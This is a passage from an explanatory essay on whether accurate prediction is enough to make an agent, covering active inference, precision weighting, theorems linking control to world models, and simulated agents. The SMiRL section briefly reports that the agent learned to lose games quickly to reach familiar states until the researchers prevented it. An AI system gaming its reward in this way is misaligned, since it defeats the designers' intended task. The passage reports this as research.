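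The agent's choices can still form a circle by chance, because the softmax rule makes them partly random. If the agent chose once between each pair of fruits, using the C above, its three choices would form a circle about 21% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 4% of the time at 0.25. These circles would run equally often in both directions, whereas the forecaster's preferences always run in the same direction.

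A modeller can also reproduce the forecaster's preferences by describing the outcomes more finely. If an apple chosen over a pear counts as a different outcome from an apple chosen over an orange, there are six outcomes, and C can give a higher probability to the one she prefers in each pair. Each outcome then has a single probability, yet the agent keeps paying the trader. How much consistency C guarantees therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes.

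### Preferences that change over time

As *Prior preferences in active inference agents* explains, C can also specify different goals at different time steps, which gives the agent a path to follow. For example, an agent might prefer to be at the station at nine, on a train at ten and at its destination by noon. This schedule is consistent because the modeller wrote all of it in advance.

People's preferences often change without such a schedule. A woman might most want an orange at breakfast, a pear at lunch and an apple at supper. If she wakes up with an apple and pays £1 for each exchange, by the evening she will have spent £3 and be back to having an apple, although her preferences were consistent at every moment. This is a mistake only if she has an aim that covers the whole day, such as saving money.

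Plans often fail even when the planner's predictions are accurate. On Monday, a student wants to spend Friday evening revising, but she correctly predicts that by Friday she will want to go to a party. She can use this forecast to protect her plan, perhaps by arranging to revise with a friend. But on Friday she can use the same skill to choose an excuse her friend will accept. Her forecasts help her act on whichever preference she has at the time, but they don't determine whether Monday's preference should override Friday's.

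If a plan is a prediction, as in the theory based on optimistic priors, accurate beliefs can even weaken it. A student who has gone out on each of the last nine Fridays has good evidence that she won't follow her plan, as the runner did before her first few runs.

A related difficulty is that active inference combines utilities and priors into a single, fixed "desired prior", according to *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018). A modeller therefore cannot optimise what an agent values separately from the actions it is inclined to take. Modelling the student who keeps going out requires this separation, because she wants to revise but usually doesn't.

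### What sets precision

Active inference ranks conflicting predictions by their precision, whereas other theories rank them by value. According to *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, precision also determines the balance between higher and lower levels of the hierarchy. Both the ranking and the balance therefore depend on what sets precision.

In statistics, precision measures reliability, not importance. Suppose a man is reading when he feels a distinct itch on his ankle and notices a faint smell that might be smoke. The itch is the more reliable signal. If precision reflected only reliability, he would scratch his ankle before checking the kitchen. The smell takes priority only if its weight reflects how bad a fire would be, and such a weight represents value.

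Junker and colleagues object to one possible explanation, that the man adjusts the precision himself because he cares more about the fire. They argue that this would bring desire back into the theory without acknowledging it. It would also commit the homunculus fallacy, which is to explain an agent's choices by supposing that a smaller agent inside it makes them.

Another answer is that a higher level of the hierarchy sets the precision. *Expected Free Energy Formalizes Conflict Underlying Defense in Freudian Psychoanalysis* gives the example of someone who clenches her fists but does not conclude that she is angry, because a higher level favours the explanation that she must do this to avoid being frightened. But something must then set the precision of the higher level, and of any level above that.

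This regress can end without a hidden chooser. An empty stomach can release hormones that increase the weight of predictions about food, and no part of the process needs to understand what food is for. A choice might also emerge from competition between many processes, as an election has a result that no single voter decided. Burr's *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain* takes up distributed consensus in an embodied account of decision-making. These replies can answer the homunculus objection. But they place the priorities in how the body is built or in the rules of the competition, and two bodies could differ in these while predicting the world equally well.

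Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, describe two hierarchies. A control hierarchy determines how to achieve goals, and a motivational hierarchy infers which goals matter in the present context and sets their precision. In their main example, a diner is deciding whether to have dessert. Because she knows she is in a restaurant, she would ask a waiter for it instead of helping herself from the trolley. Her hunger makes the dessert more attractive and her diet makes it less so, but she may set the diet aside because it is her birthday.

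Inference has a role here, since the diner has to know what day it is. But her friend, who is also on a diet and celebrating a birthday, might have equally accurate beliefs and order an apple because she gives the birthday less weight relative to the diet. Pezzulo and colleagues say that the motivational hierarchy needs a learned model of incentives, and they list as an open question how their scheme relates to the usual distinction between belief and desire.

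Kiverstein and colleagues instead explain priorities through feeling. They draw on proposals that arousal, such as a faster heartbeat, tracks how much uncertainty the brain expects, and that valence, how good or bad things feel, tracks how well a course of action is reducing errors. A person feels good and relies on her plan when the action is going well, but loses confidence in the plan and falls back on habit when it is going badly. Kiverstein and colleagues also count habits and skills among the first priors, which earlier work had limited to bodily needs. This helps explain why people pursue dangerous thrills that conflict with those needs.

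Kiverstein and colleagues compare three agents, one who strongly wants ice cream, one who wants it slightly and one who doesn't want it at all. Smith and colleagues (2022) had explained the difference by the size of the prediction error between each agent's present situation and the future it prefers. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why an agent could not have a large error of this kind and remain unmoved. They answer that ice cream has to matter to the agent, and that affect makes it matter. They defend predictive processing, but their answer supports the critics' view that a large prediction error is not enough to motivate an agent.

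Kiverstein and colleagues explain how an animal selects actions without positing an inner chooser. A cat about to pounce on a mouse is also ready to respond to the neighbour's dog, or to lie in the sun once it has caught the mouse. On their account, the cat is drawn to whichever action seems likely to bring it closer to equilibrium with its surroundings. They call this improving one's grip on a situation, as when a gallery visitor finds the right distance from which to look at a painting.

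This describes skilled, flexible behaviour well, but it explains less about keeping to a plan. A student at a party may have an excellent grip on the situation while neglecting her plan to study. Falling back on habit when things feel bad could also end a plan too early. Someone learning the violin may feel bad about her playing for a year, and she needs a reason to continue that does not depend on how well today's practice is going.

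### Ties and intentions

Precision cannot settle a choice between two equally precise predictions. Philosophers call a choice with no reason to prefer either option a Buridan case, after the story of a donkey that starves midway between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the donkey predicts with equal precision both that it is one metre to the left and that it is one metre to the right, the precision-weighted average is the spot where it already stands. A better model would keep the two possibilities separate, but the donkey would still have to pick one.

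People do pick one option in such cases, and Junker and colleagues give the examples of holiday destinations and items on a menu. They also cite a similar problem about attention that Ransom and colleagues raised in 2017. If two films play on top of each other and are equally clear, a viewer can still decide to follow one. Clark replied that the viewer predicts she is already watching that film, which raises the expected precision of its signals and makes the prediction come true.

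On this view, some deeper or changing prior always breaks the tie. Junker and colleagues object that this denies that real ties exist. It also infers the viewer's preference from whatever she does, so it cannot account for people acting against their strongest desire. Clark may be right about many apparent ties, since few options are exactly equal. But without independent evidence of the prior, his reply has the same weakness as explaining a rollercoaster ride by an expectation of excitement.

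A referee suggested to Junker and colleagues that random noise in the brain could break the tie. They reply that this also amounts to denying the phenomenon, because options disturbed by noise are no longer equal. This reply is less convincing, because a coin toss can decide between two equally good hotels without making either one better, and noise could do the same. Agents that use expected free energy already choose this way, since the softmax rule gives equally good policies equal probabilities.

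Sticking to a choice is a harder problem than making it. Suppose a woman finds Lisbon and Prague equally attractive and spends five evenings planning a holiday. If noise determines her choice anew each evening, the chance that she plans for the same city on all five is 1 in 16. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need intentions to keep their plans stable. Once she has formed an intention to go to Lisbon, even arbitrarily, it motivates her to go and shapes her further planning, so she looks at flights to Lisbon and stops comparing the two cities. According to Junker and colleagues, nothing in the optimistic theory could fill this role.

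The newer theory has two candidates for what an intention is. The first is a preferred latent state, a hidden state of the world that the agent expects to bring about. Friston and colleagues have proposed that agents with intentions have such states, but Junker and colleagues doubt that these differ enough from beliefs and desires to do what Bratman requires of intentions. The second candidate is the policy the agent has selected. This would reduce intentions to combinations of beliefs and desires, a reduction that some philosophers accept and others reject.

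A selected policy can persist to some extent. In *pymdp*, an agent's confidence in a policy depends on the policy's expected free energy and on how well it accounts for the agent's observations so far. Once the woman has booked a flight to Lisbon, the booking is evidence that she is following the Lisbon policy. Accurate beliefs about her past actions can therefore help to stabilise her plan, which is a point in favour of prediction. But before she books anything, both policies fit her past equally well, so her observations cannot stop her from changing her mind every evening.

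### Slow goals and fast actions

Hierarchical models offer a more complete explanation of how plans last. In the model that Pezzulo and colleagues describe, higher levels change more slowly than lower ones and set the lower levels' goals. The diner's belief that she is having a meal in a restaurant lasts all evening and gives the lower levels a series of smaller goals, such as reading the menu, calling the waiter and ordering. Feedback from the lower levels lets the higher level adjust the plan, but the lower levels don't re-evaluate at every step whether to eat out.

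Success can also reinforce a plan, because a goal looks more achievable as it gets closer, and this raises the precision of the policy that leads to it. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest this is why people find it hard to start a task and then hard to abandon it, even when the reward is small. They also note that people often refuse to exchange a goal for another outcome of equal or greater value, which theories of utility maximisation do not predict.

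Pezzulo and colleagues simulated an agent that could accept a low offer immediately or wait up to 16 trials for a higher one, at the risk that the low offer would disappear. In one run, the agent waited until the high offer arrived and accepted it at the tenth choice point. In another, the low offer disappeared at the fifth. The agent needed prediction to wait, because it had to represent its future actions, but the researchers had already given it a stronger preference for the high offer.

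Accuracy can partly explain why the higher levels change slowly. A meal lasts an evening, so a model that represented it as ending every few seconds would predict badly. Accuracy explains the persistence of goals less well, because a diet lasts only as long as the person keeps to it. A model that predicted two days would be accurate if she gave up after two days, as would one that predicted a year if she continued that long. The length of the diet determines which prediction is correct, so the accuracy of the prediction cannot explain why the diet lasted.

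Agents can also persist too long. Pezzulo and colleagues explain that overtraining can give lower levels too much precision, so that a habit continues even when its outcome has lost its value. They leave open how the brain avoids both giving up too early and pursuing goals it cannot reach. A full account of stable plans would have to explain this, because an agent that never reconsidered its plans would often act foolishly even though its plans were stable.

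### Several predictors in one mind

In these hierarchical models, higher levels coordinate the lower ones. Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, describes a less unified mind. He suggests that many subsystems each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, predict its desired state, and signal an error when reality differs. A person's decisions result from the interaction of these subsystems, so the person's goals might be inconsistent even if each subsystem's goals are consistent.

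The forecaster's circular preferences could arise this way. Suppose three subsystems, concerned with taste, health and cost, make equally accurate predictions about the fruit but rank it differently:

| Subsystem | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Apple | Pear | Orange |
| Health | Pear | Orange | Apple |
| Cost | Orange | Apple | Pear |

If the subsystems decide by majority vote, the apple beats the pear, the pear beats the orange and the orange beats the apple, each by two votes to one. If they instead give three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, every fruit scores six. This removes the cycle but leaves the forecaster with a Buridan case, a tie that gives it no reason to choose one fruit over another. Giving one subsystem more weight would break the tie, but something would then have to determine that weight.

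Kulveit expects people to be more consistent when one subsystem is mainly in control, or when several can bargain or combine their aims. He warns that even a successful compromise may not last. This fits his observation that people usually trade stocks for money sensibly, but exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. If some process selected such a mind for consistent choices, he thinks one subsystem might take control and eliminate the others. The person would be more consistent, but not because any subsystem had learned to predict better.

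Kulveit presents this as his best guess, notes that he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience, and accepts that some kinds of interaction bring people close to maximising a single utility function. A commenter objected that the argument about many agents does not need predictive processing, and that predictive processing holds that systems driven by prediction error do act like agents. The first point is right, since three people on a committee could produce the same circle of preferences. The second assumes that the subsystems already have a way to settle their disagreements, which taste, health and cost could still need even if they agreed on every fact about the fruit.

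## Theorems: what competent control implies about models, and what models imply about control

According to several theorems, any sufficiently competent agent has a model of its environment. These theorems are the best formal support for the view that agents need accurate prediction. They don't show that accurate prediction is enough to produce an agent, because it doesn't follow that anything with a model is an agent. Driving from London to Rome without directions requires knowing the route, but a person can know the route without having a car or wanting to go.

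### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that control requires a model. Engineers had until then treated modelling as just one useful method. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to control an outcome, such as an airport control tower or a hunter aiming at a pheasant. The regulator's action and the state of the rest of the system together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby assume that the states occur with fixed probabilities, and they count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, is as low as possible.

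Suppose the temperature outside is 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and an air-conditioning unit can raise the indoor temperature by 10 degrees, lower it by 10 or leave it alone. A regulator that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the indoor temperature is zero. The theorem generalises this by showing that, in the simplest optimal regulator, the system's state determines the regulator's action.

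The proof first shows that an optimal regulator must produce a single outcome in each state. If a regulator heated on some cold days and did nothing on others, so that the room was at 20 degrees on some and 10 on others, shifting probability from the rarer of these outcomes to the more common one would lower the entropy. That regulator would therefore not be optimal. An optimal regulator may still have several ways of producing the same outcome, such as two identical heaters, but always using the same heater changes no outcome and leaves one action for each state.

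In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean that their parts match one to one. But if the weather had a thousand states and the unit three settings, a regulator with three responses could satisfy the theorem. It would not need to forecast tomorrow's weather or represent what another setting would have done. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof does not cover every good regulator. A regulator that tossed a coin to choose between the two heaters would do just as well, although the weather would not determine its action. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex".

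The entropy measure also doesn't depend on which outcome the regulator produces. If the unit could also raise the temperature by 20 degrees, it could hold the room at 30 degrees in all weathers, and this would count as equal to holding it at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby discuss another definition of success, which requires the outcome to fall within a set of good events, but their proof doesn't use it. They still conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem supports a much narrower claim about how the simplest optimal regulators behave, and it doesn't cover learning.

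### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues keep the aim of the older theorem but change what counts as a model. In their setting, an agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps, without randomness. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a signal, and the agent's internal state changes in response. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This definition covers both an animal regulating its own body and a thermostat regulating a room, and it doesn't require the agent to observe everything in its environment.

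A thermostat shows how the theorem works. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when its sensor signals 24 degrees and on when it signals 20, and it gets no other information. If the heater starts on and the room starts between 20 and 23 degrees, the room will always stay between 20 and 24. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 20 to 23 degrees whenever the heater is on, and at 21 to 24 whenever it is off.

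These beliefs change as they should. If the room is between 20 and 23 degrees and warms by one degree, it will be between 21 and 24. A signal of 24 switches the heater off, and the new belief, 21 to 24, includes the true temperature. This belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget what it doesn't need. They prove that an observer can always attribute consistent beliefs of this kind to a good regulator.

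The theorem also holds in the other direction, but this does not establish the sufficiency claim, because the condition requires more than beliefs. The observer must also attribute a goal to the agent, and every state of the environment that the agent considers possible must satisfy that goal. If the goal is to keep the room at 19 to 25 degrees, the thermostat's beliefs meet this condition. If the observer instead attributes a goal of 10 to 15 degrees, the thermostat's beliefs are unchanged and still true, but it fails as a regulator.

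The theorem's main limit is that the model can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without changing its internal state, and the theorem allows an observer to say it has one permanent belief about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They conclude that their result gives engineers no reason to start every design by building a model. They also say it is not obvious how to extend the result to systems that involve chance. Their argument resembles some versions of the free energy principle, though they don't know whether the two are precisely related. Their argument also has a similar weakness, since a definition that includes doorstops is even less demanding than one that includes birch trees.

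### What robust and general agents must have learned

Two newer results use stricter standards for competence and imply more substantial models. In the first, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider a decision task in which an agent has to keep performing well when conditions change. They prove that any agent able to do this must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, however it was trained and built.

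A shopkeeper who closes his shutters whenever the barometer falls will do well until someone tampers with the needle. He will then close them on a fine day unless he has learned that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. An agent that always worked in the same conditions could succeed without this causal model, which limits the result. Richens and Everitt also point out that such a model can help find the best policy for any objective. The model therefore doesn't determine which objective the agent has.

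*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The probability of moving from one state to another under each action never changes. The agent is given a goal, such as reaching a certain place and then pressing a certain button, and chooses actions to achieve it. The number of steps in the goal is its depth, n. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent's chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent must be at least 90% as likely to succeed.

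Their proof recovers the model by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's key opens a stiff lock with probability 0.7. Someone offers the robot two goals for its next ten attempts, to open the lock more than k times or to open it k times or fewer. The first goal is the better choice when k is 6 or less, and the second when k is 7 or more. The value at which the robot switches therefore reveals that it treats the probability as about 0.7. Repeating this for other actions and states gives an estimate of how the whole environment works. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate of it, the error is at most

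|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the model's error is about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and 0.03 at a depth of 501. Even agents that often fail need accurate models to carry out long plans. An agent only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one must still be accurate to within about 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001.

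The same formula does not require an agent to learn the probabilities of rare events accurately. At a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, its estimate of a probability of 0.001 could be wrong by 0.007, several times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing definite about these probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it always chooses the best action. To choose between two buttons, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether their probabilities of working were 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1.

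This is much better evidence than the older theorem that planning requires prediction. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that its preferences are consistent. They also report that their method recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. Their assumptions about the environment are more restrictive. One is that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true for living things because they cannot return from death. Another is that the agent sees everything, but this may be less of an obstacle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives related theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

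### A perfect weather model connected to nothing

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model. Their own method derives the model from behaviour and a goal. Each inference needs two of the three, so none derives goals or behaviour from a model alone.

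A computer could store the correct probability of every change in the weather but have no screen and no link to any other machine. It would control nothing, even though it would contain the kind of model that Richens and colleagues extract from a general agent.

Defenders can repeat that a fair test needs a system that can act. So suppose engineers connect the computer to cloud-seeding aircraft and extend its model to predict the effect of every flight perfectly. The computer still needs a rule for choosing flights. A farmer would choose flights that bring rain, and a couple planning an outdoor wedding would choose flights that prevent it. If the engineers make the computer choose at random, it will act and correctly predict the results, but its flights will serve no goal.

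A defender might suggest that the computer choose the flights that keep its prediction error lowest. If it can predict the result of every flight with certainty, the error is always zero and the rule gives no basis for choosing. If the weather is partly random, the computer will choose flights that make the weather more predictable, and it may try to produce constant drizzle. It would then have something like a goal, but the goal would come from the rule, since the model was equally accurate when dice chose the flights.

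Engineers who build agents also treat prediction and choice as separate abilities. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes the 2025 theorem to show that general-purpose agents need world models, and tries both separating the model from the agent and combining them. An agent with a perfect model, a goal and enough computing power could find the best course of action. This is less certain when the model is imperfect, and some trained agents get no better at control when their models improve.

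### Errors that make action possible

The theorems allow an agent's model to be somewhat inaccurate, but they don't show any benefit from inaccuracy. Wiese (2017) argues in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* that if active inference is correct, action requires one kind of inaccuracy, which occurs in sensory attenuation. To let a movement start, the brain underestimates the precision of the signals from the resting arm, regardless of how noisy they actually are.

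Some errors are tolerable without being useful in this way. A cheap watch that loses ten seconds a day is good enough for most purposes, but it would be no worse if it kept better time. A car's convex rear-view mirror makes objects look further away than they are, which is an acceptable side effect of a wider view. Wiese gives the example of parents who overrate their children. If this makes them better parents, a more accurate opinion would do harm. He puts the low precision estimate in the same group because correcting it would leave a person almost unable to start moving.

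The brain could instead leave the estimate accurate and hold the prediction of movement with even greater precision. Wiese replies that this leads to worse errors. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, agents that did this inferred, incorrectly, that an outside force was pushing against them. Clark suggested that lowering the precision should not count as a misrepresentation if it is a way of directing attention and the brain does it optimally. Wiese replies that an estimate can be the best one for starting a movement and still be wrong about how reliable the signal is.

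It is less clear whether the prediction of movement is itself false. The predicted position differs from the actual one before the arm moves, but a desire can also differ from reality without being a misrepresentation, as when someone wants a hot cup of tea and does not have one. Wiese leaves the question open because predictions in active inference may not have a single direction of fit. Every voluntary movement begins with a false prediction only if that prediction works like a belief.

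All this depends on active inference being the right account of movement. Vance offers an account in which the brain can track the arm accurately throughout, so movement needs no such error. Wiese's main evidence against such accounts is a study of tickling by Van Doorn and colleagues. Earlier researchers had found that people could tickle themselves better if a robot disturbed the movement, and thought this was because the touch was harder to predict. Van Doorn and colleagues hid the disturbances from their participants, and the effect disappeared. Wiese concludes that attention matters more than predictability. This is plausible, but he uses attention to explain both why noticed disturbances strengthened the tickle in the earlier study and why looking out for them weakened it in a later experiment. He accepts that part of this explanation needs further testing.

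### Accurate about what, and for whom

Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, questions whether the brain aims at accuracy. He holds that its models serve "pragmatic success, not veridical representation". On his reading of the free energy principle, the brain models only the parts of the world that affect the body's survival. This answers a worry he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, that nothing would stop a model inside the head from growing until it copied the whole universe. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes artificial systems as modelling different parts of the world in different detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

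Williams argues that effective action needs a sufficiently accurate model of how the variables that matter depend on one another. He compares the brain's model to a map, which guides a traveller only as far as its structure matches the terrain. An animal can ignore the chemistry of a berry's colour, but it must be right about whether eating the berry will make it ill. This fits the results of Richens and colleagues, in which agents must learn common transitions accurately but can neglect rare ones. For Williams, accuracy serves ends the organism already has, so the body's needs determine which facts the model must represent accurately.

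In *Getting the World Right*, Schlicht and Venter (2019) follow the philosopher François Recanati in holding that a mental state's accuracy depends on what it represents, what kind of state it is and whose state it is. A man can remember a coffee mug in front of him, see one there now, or expect one tomorrow. He represents the same thing each time, but only seeing requires that a mug in front of him is causing the experience now. The perceiver matters too, because a mug within his reach may be out of reach for a colleague across the desk. Schlicht and Venter therefore favour Clark's version of predictive processing, in which the brain represents the world in terms of what this particular agent can do.

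Their distinction helps make sense of the prediction that starts a movement. While the man's hand is still on the desk, "My hand is on the mug" is false as a perception but may be true as an expectation about the next second. However, he can represent the mug as within reach whether or not he wants coffee.

### One false prediction among true ones

A false prediction about oneself can be useful if it affects only the choice of action. Suppose a woman leaves home at 7:30 or 7:50, equally often, to catch an 8:00 train. If she leaves at 7:30, she has a 90% chance of catching it. If she leaves at 7:50, she catches it only when it is delayed, which happens 20% of the time. An accurate forecast therefore gives her a 55% chance overall.

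Now suppose she has an optimistic prior and assumes she is certain to catch the train. Using Bayes' rule, she infers that she left at 7:30 with probability 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If she then chooses to leave at 7:30 with that probability, her chance of catching the train rises from 55% to 77%, which is still below the certainty she assumed.

This works only because her other beliefs are accurate. If she wrongly thought that leaving at 7:50 also gave her a 90% chance, the inference would favour neither time, and her chance would stay at 55%. She must also not let the false prediction change her beliefs about facts she can't control. Otherwise, like the person who concluded that the ice had held, she would make an optimistic inference and raise her estimate of the chance of a delay from 20% to 35%.

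She could use the same true beliefs equally well with the opposite prediction. If she treated missing the train as certain, she would infer a departure at 7:50 with probability 0.89, and her chance of catching the train would fall to 28%.

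## Simulations: agents built to predict well

A programmer has to write down everything a simulated agent starts with, so if the agent ends up pursuing a goal, we can check whether the goal came from its predictions or from the code, the training data or the rules of its environment.

### A car that expects to reach the hilltop

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) describes a simulated agent that first watched a successful sequence and then reproduced it. The task was the mountain-car problem, a standard test for learning algorithms. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up from the valley. It has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gain momentum, so an agent that always moved towards its goal would fail.

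The agent received no reward. Friston and colleagues started from a distribution of desired states centred on the parking place. They built a version of the landscape with extra forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned those forces until they carried the car to the parking place. The agent spent 16 trials in this modified landscape with its ability to act switched off. Random pushes moved the car away, the extra forces brought it back, and the agent learned to predict this motion.

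For the test, the researchers removed the extra forces and let the agent act. It still expected to move as it had in training, so its actions supplied the missing forces. It backed up the far slope, drove to the parking place and stayed there, even in a simulated wind. The paper claims that such agents reproduce the behaviour that reinforcement learning would find, but it does not report running a reinforcement learner for comparison.

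The agent's predictions, which were accurate in the training landscape, were wrong about the ordinary hill. Friston and colleagues had switched off learning before the test. If they had left it on, the agent might have learned that the extra forces were gone and stopped expecting to reach the top. Its success therefore depended on not updating its predictions, just as shivering depends on a cold body not updating its expectation of warmth.

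Friston and colleagues accept that they could be said to have done all the hard work by building the training landscape. They reply that the agent only had to learn to predict, and that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". That reply describes the simulation fairly, but it counts against the sufficiency claim. If the forces had carried the car to a spot halfway up the other slope, the agent could have learned to predict them equally well, and it would have tried to park there.

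Another agent in the same paper expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never repeats and has no useful destination. The agent's environment would have brought it to rest, but the researchers gave this expectation very high precision, so the agent acted to follow the path and resisted forces that pushed it off. An expectation can evidently produce persistent movement even if the movement achieves nothing.

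Friston and colleagues also lowered the precision of the trained car's expectations. After the first reduction, the car rocked cautiously until it had more than enough momentum to reach the top. With less precision it went back and forth at the bottom of the hill, and with less still it no longer resisted gravity. They compare this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease. The car had learned the same thing in every case, so the difference came from how much weight it gave to what it had learned.

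The goal is more explicit in later versions. The agent in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* finds the parking place almost immediately "when supplied with a cost-function". In *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing*, the agent has a desired goal state and looks 20 time steps ahead. It reverses before climbing, whereas a car driven at full throttle towards the goal never gets past the steepest part.

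In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) designed an even simpler agent. It lives on a ring of cells, has a sensor that reads high or low depending on the concentration of a chemical, and uses a motor to try to move one way or the other. They say they "arbitrarily" gave it a desire for one spot on the ring. For part of their explanation, they keep its beliefs and desires separate, but they note that the original mathematics does not.

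In many simulations, the designers give the agent its generative model as well as its goal. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues, 2021) found that robotics research tends to emphasise learning a generative model, while such learning is almost absent from non-robotic models. A simulation that starts with a finished model can show what an agent does with accurate predictions, but not whether learning to make them would have given it a purpose.

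### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested an agent whose only reward was for finding itself in familiar situations. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. After each step, the agent receives the reward

r = ln p(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just reached, and p is a model of the states it has visited so far in the current episode. The agent then adds s to the model, so what counts as familiar changes as it acts.

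In Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been filled. If a square near the top has been filled 1% of the time, leaving it empty adds −0.01 to the reward and filling it adds −4.61. A growing pile fills squares that are usually empty, so the agent can keep the board familiar by completing rows, which then disappear. On a small 4 by 10 board, the agent learned to play without losing and did as well as an agent trained with a penalty for each loss.

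The same reward produced other skills. In the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to stay on a pedestal while the program pushed it and threw boxes at it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in these environments. In Tetris they built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows, and the humanoids jumped off the pedestal.

Avoiding surprise leads to skilled play here because the environment becomes less predictable if the agent does nothing useful. New pieces keep falling in Tetris, and new enemies keep appearing in Doom. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of the states that three agents visited. One acted at random, one sought novelty and one avoided surprise. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from each of the others and added the two differences:

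| Game | Novelty-seeker minus random | Surprise-avoider minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable environment. In Tetris, random play already creates almost as much variety as deliberate novelty-seeking, and the agent has to play well to reduce it. In Berzerk, an old Atari game, random play is nearly as repetitive as play that avoids surprise, so the agent can keep its surprise low without much skill. Berseth and colleagues therefore expect their agent to do poorly on most Atari games, though for these games they report entropies rather than scores. In a world where nothing happened unless the agent acted, the agent could keep its surprise low by doing nothing, as in the dark room.

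Even in the unstable games, the researchers had to stop the agent from seeking familiar states by losing quickly. In Doom, it learned to end each game as soon as possible because every new game began in a similar state, so they made it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it could lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, so they cleared the board after each loss and continued the episode, which meant the agent had to learn to clear rows. The reward for familiarity did not by itself make the agent try to survive, although a defender could reasonably say that these changes made the games more lifelike, since an animal cannot start again after it dies.

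The humanoids depended less on such arrangements. When Berseth and colleagues kept every episode the same length, so that a fall no longer ended it early, the humanoids still learned to fall less often on the cliff and the pedestal, but they had more difficulty on a moving treadmill.

The agent's model of Tetris was also very simple. It treated every square separately and did not predict where the next piece would land, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm worked out which moves earned the most reward. In one Doom game and two of the humanoid tasks, the agent did learn faster with a better model, which used a neural network to compress the agent's observations. But the Tetris result shows that an agent can play skilfully with a poor predictor if it has a suitable reward.

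Berseth and colleagues also chose what the agent tried to build. Its record of the board normally starts empty, but in one experiment they first filled it with a pattern chosen by a user, either a box or a checkerboard. The agent then arranged its pieces to resemble that pattern. The reward rule stayed the same, and the goal came from the first entries in the record, much as the car's goal came from its training landscape.

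One task required the agent to accept surprise now to avoid it later. It had to escape enemies through doors whose positions changed each episode and reach a room the enemies could not enter. An agent that only avoided surprise explored too little to find the room. With an extra reward for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and lowered it afterwards. This resembles keeping to a plan, but the agent needed the extra reward to discover it.

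Engineers have also used surprise avoidance to support goals they chose themselves. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes an agent for a simulated energy system. Its designers still had to specify its goal, managing energy use, and they added 0.12 times the surprise-avoidance reward to the reward for that goal. Energy use was steadier with the combined reward than with the main reward alone.

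### The noisy television

Other researchers reward agents for making prediction errors, so that the agents seek out what they cannot yet predict and collect the experience they need to learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the approach and its main problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The problem is that learning removes errors caused by ignorance but not those caused by chance.

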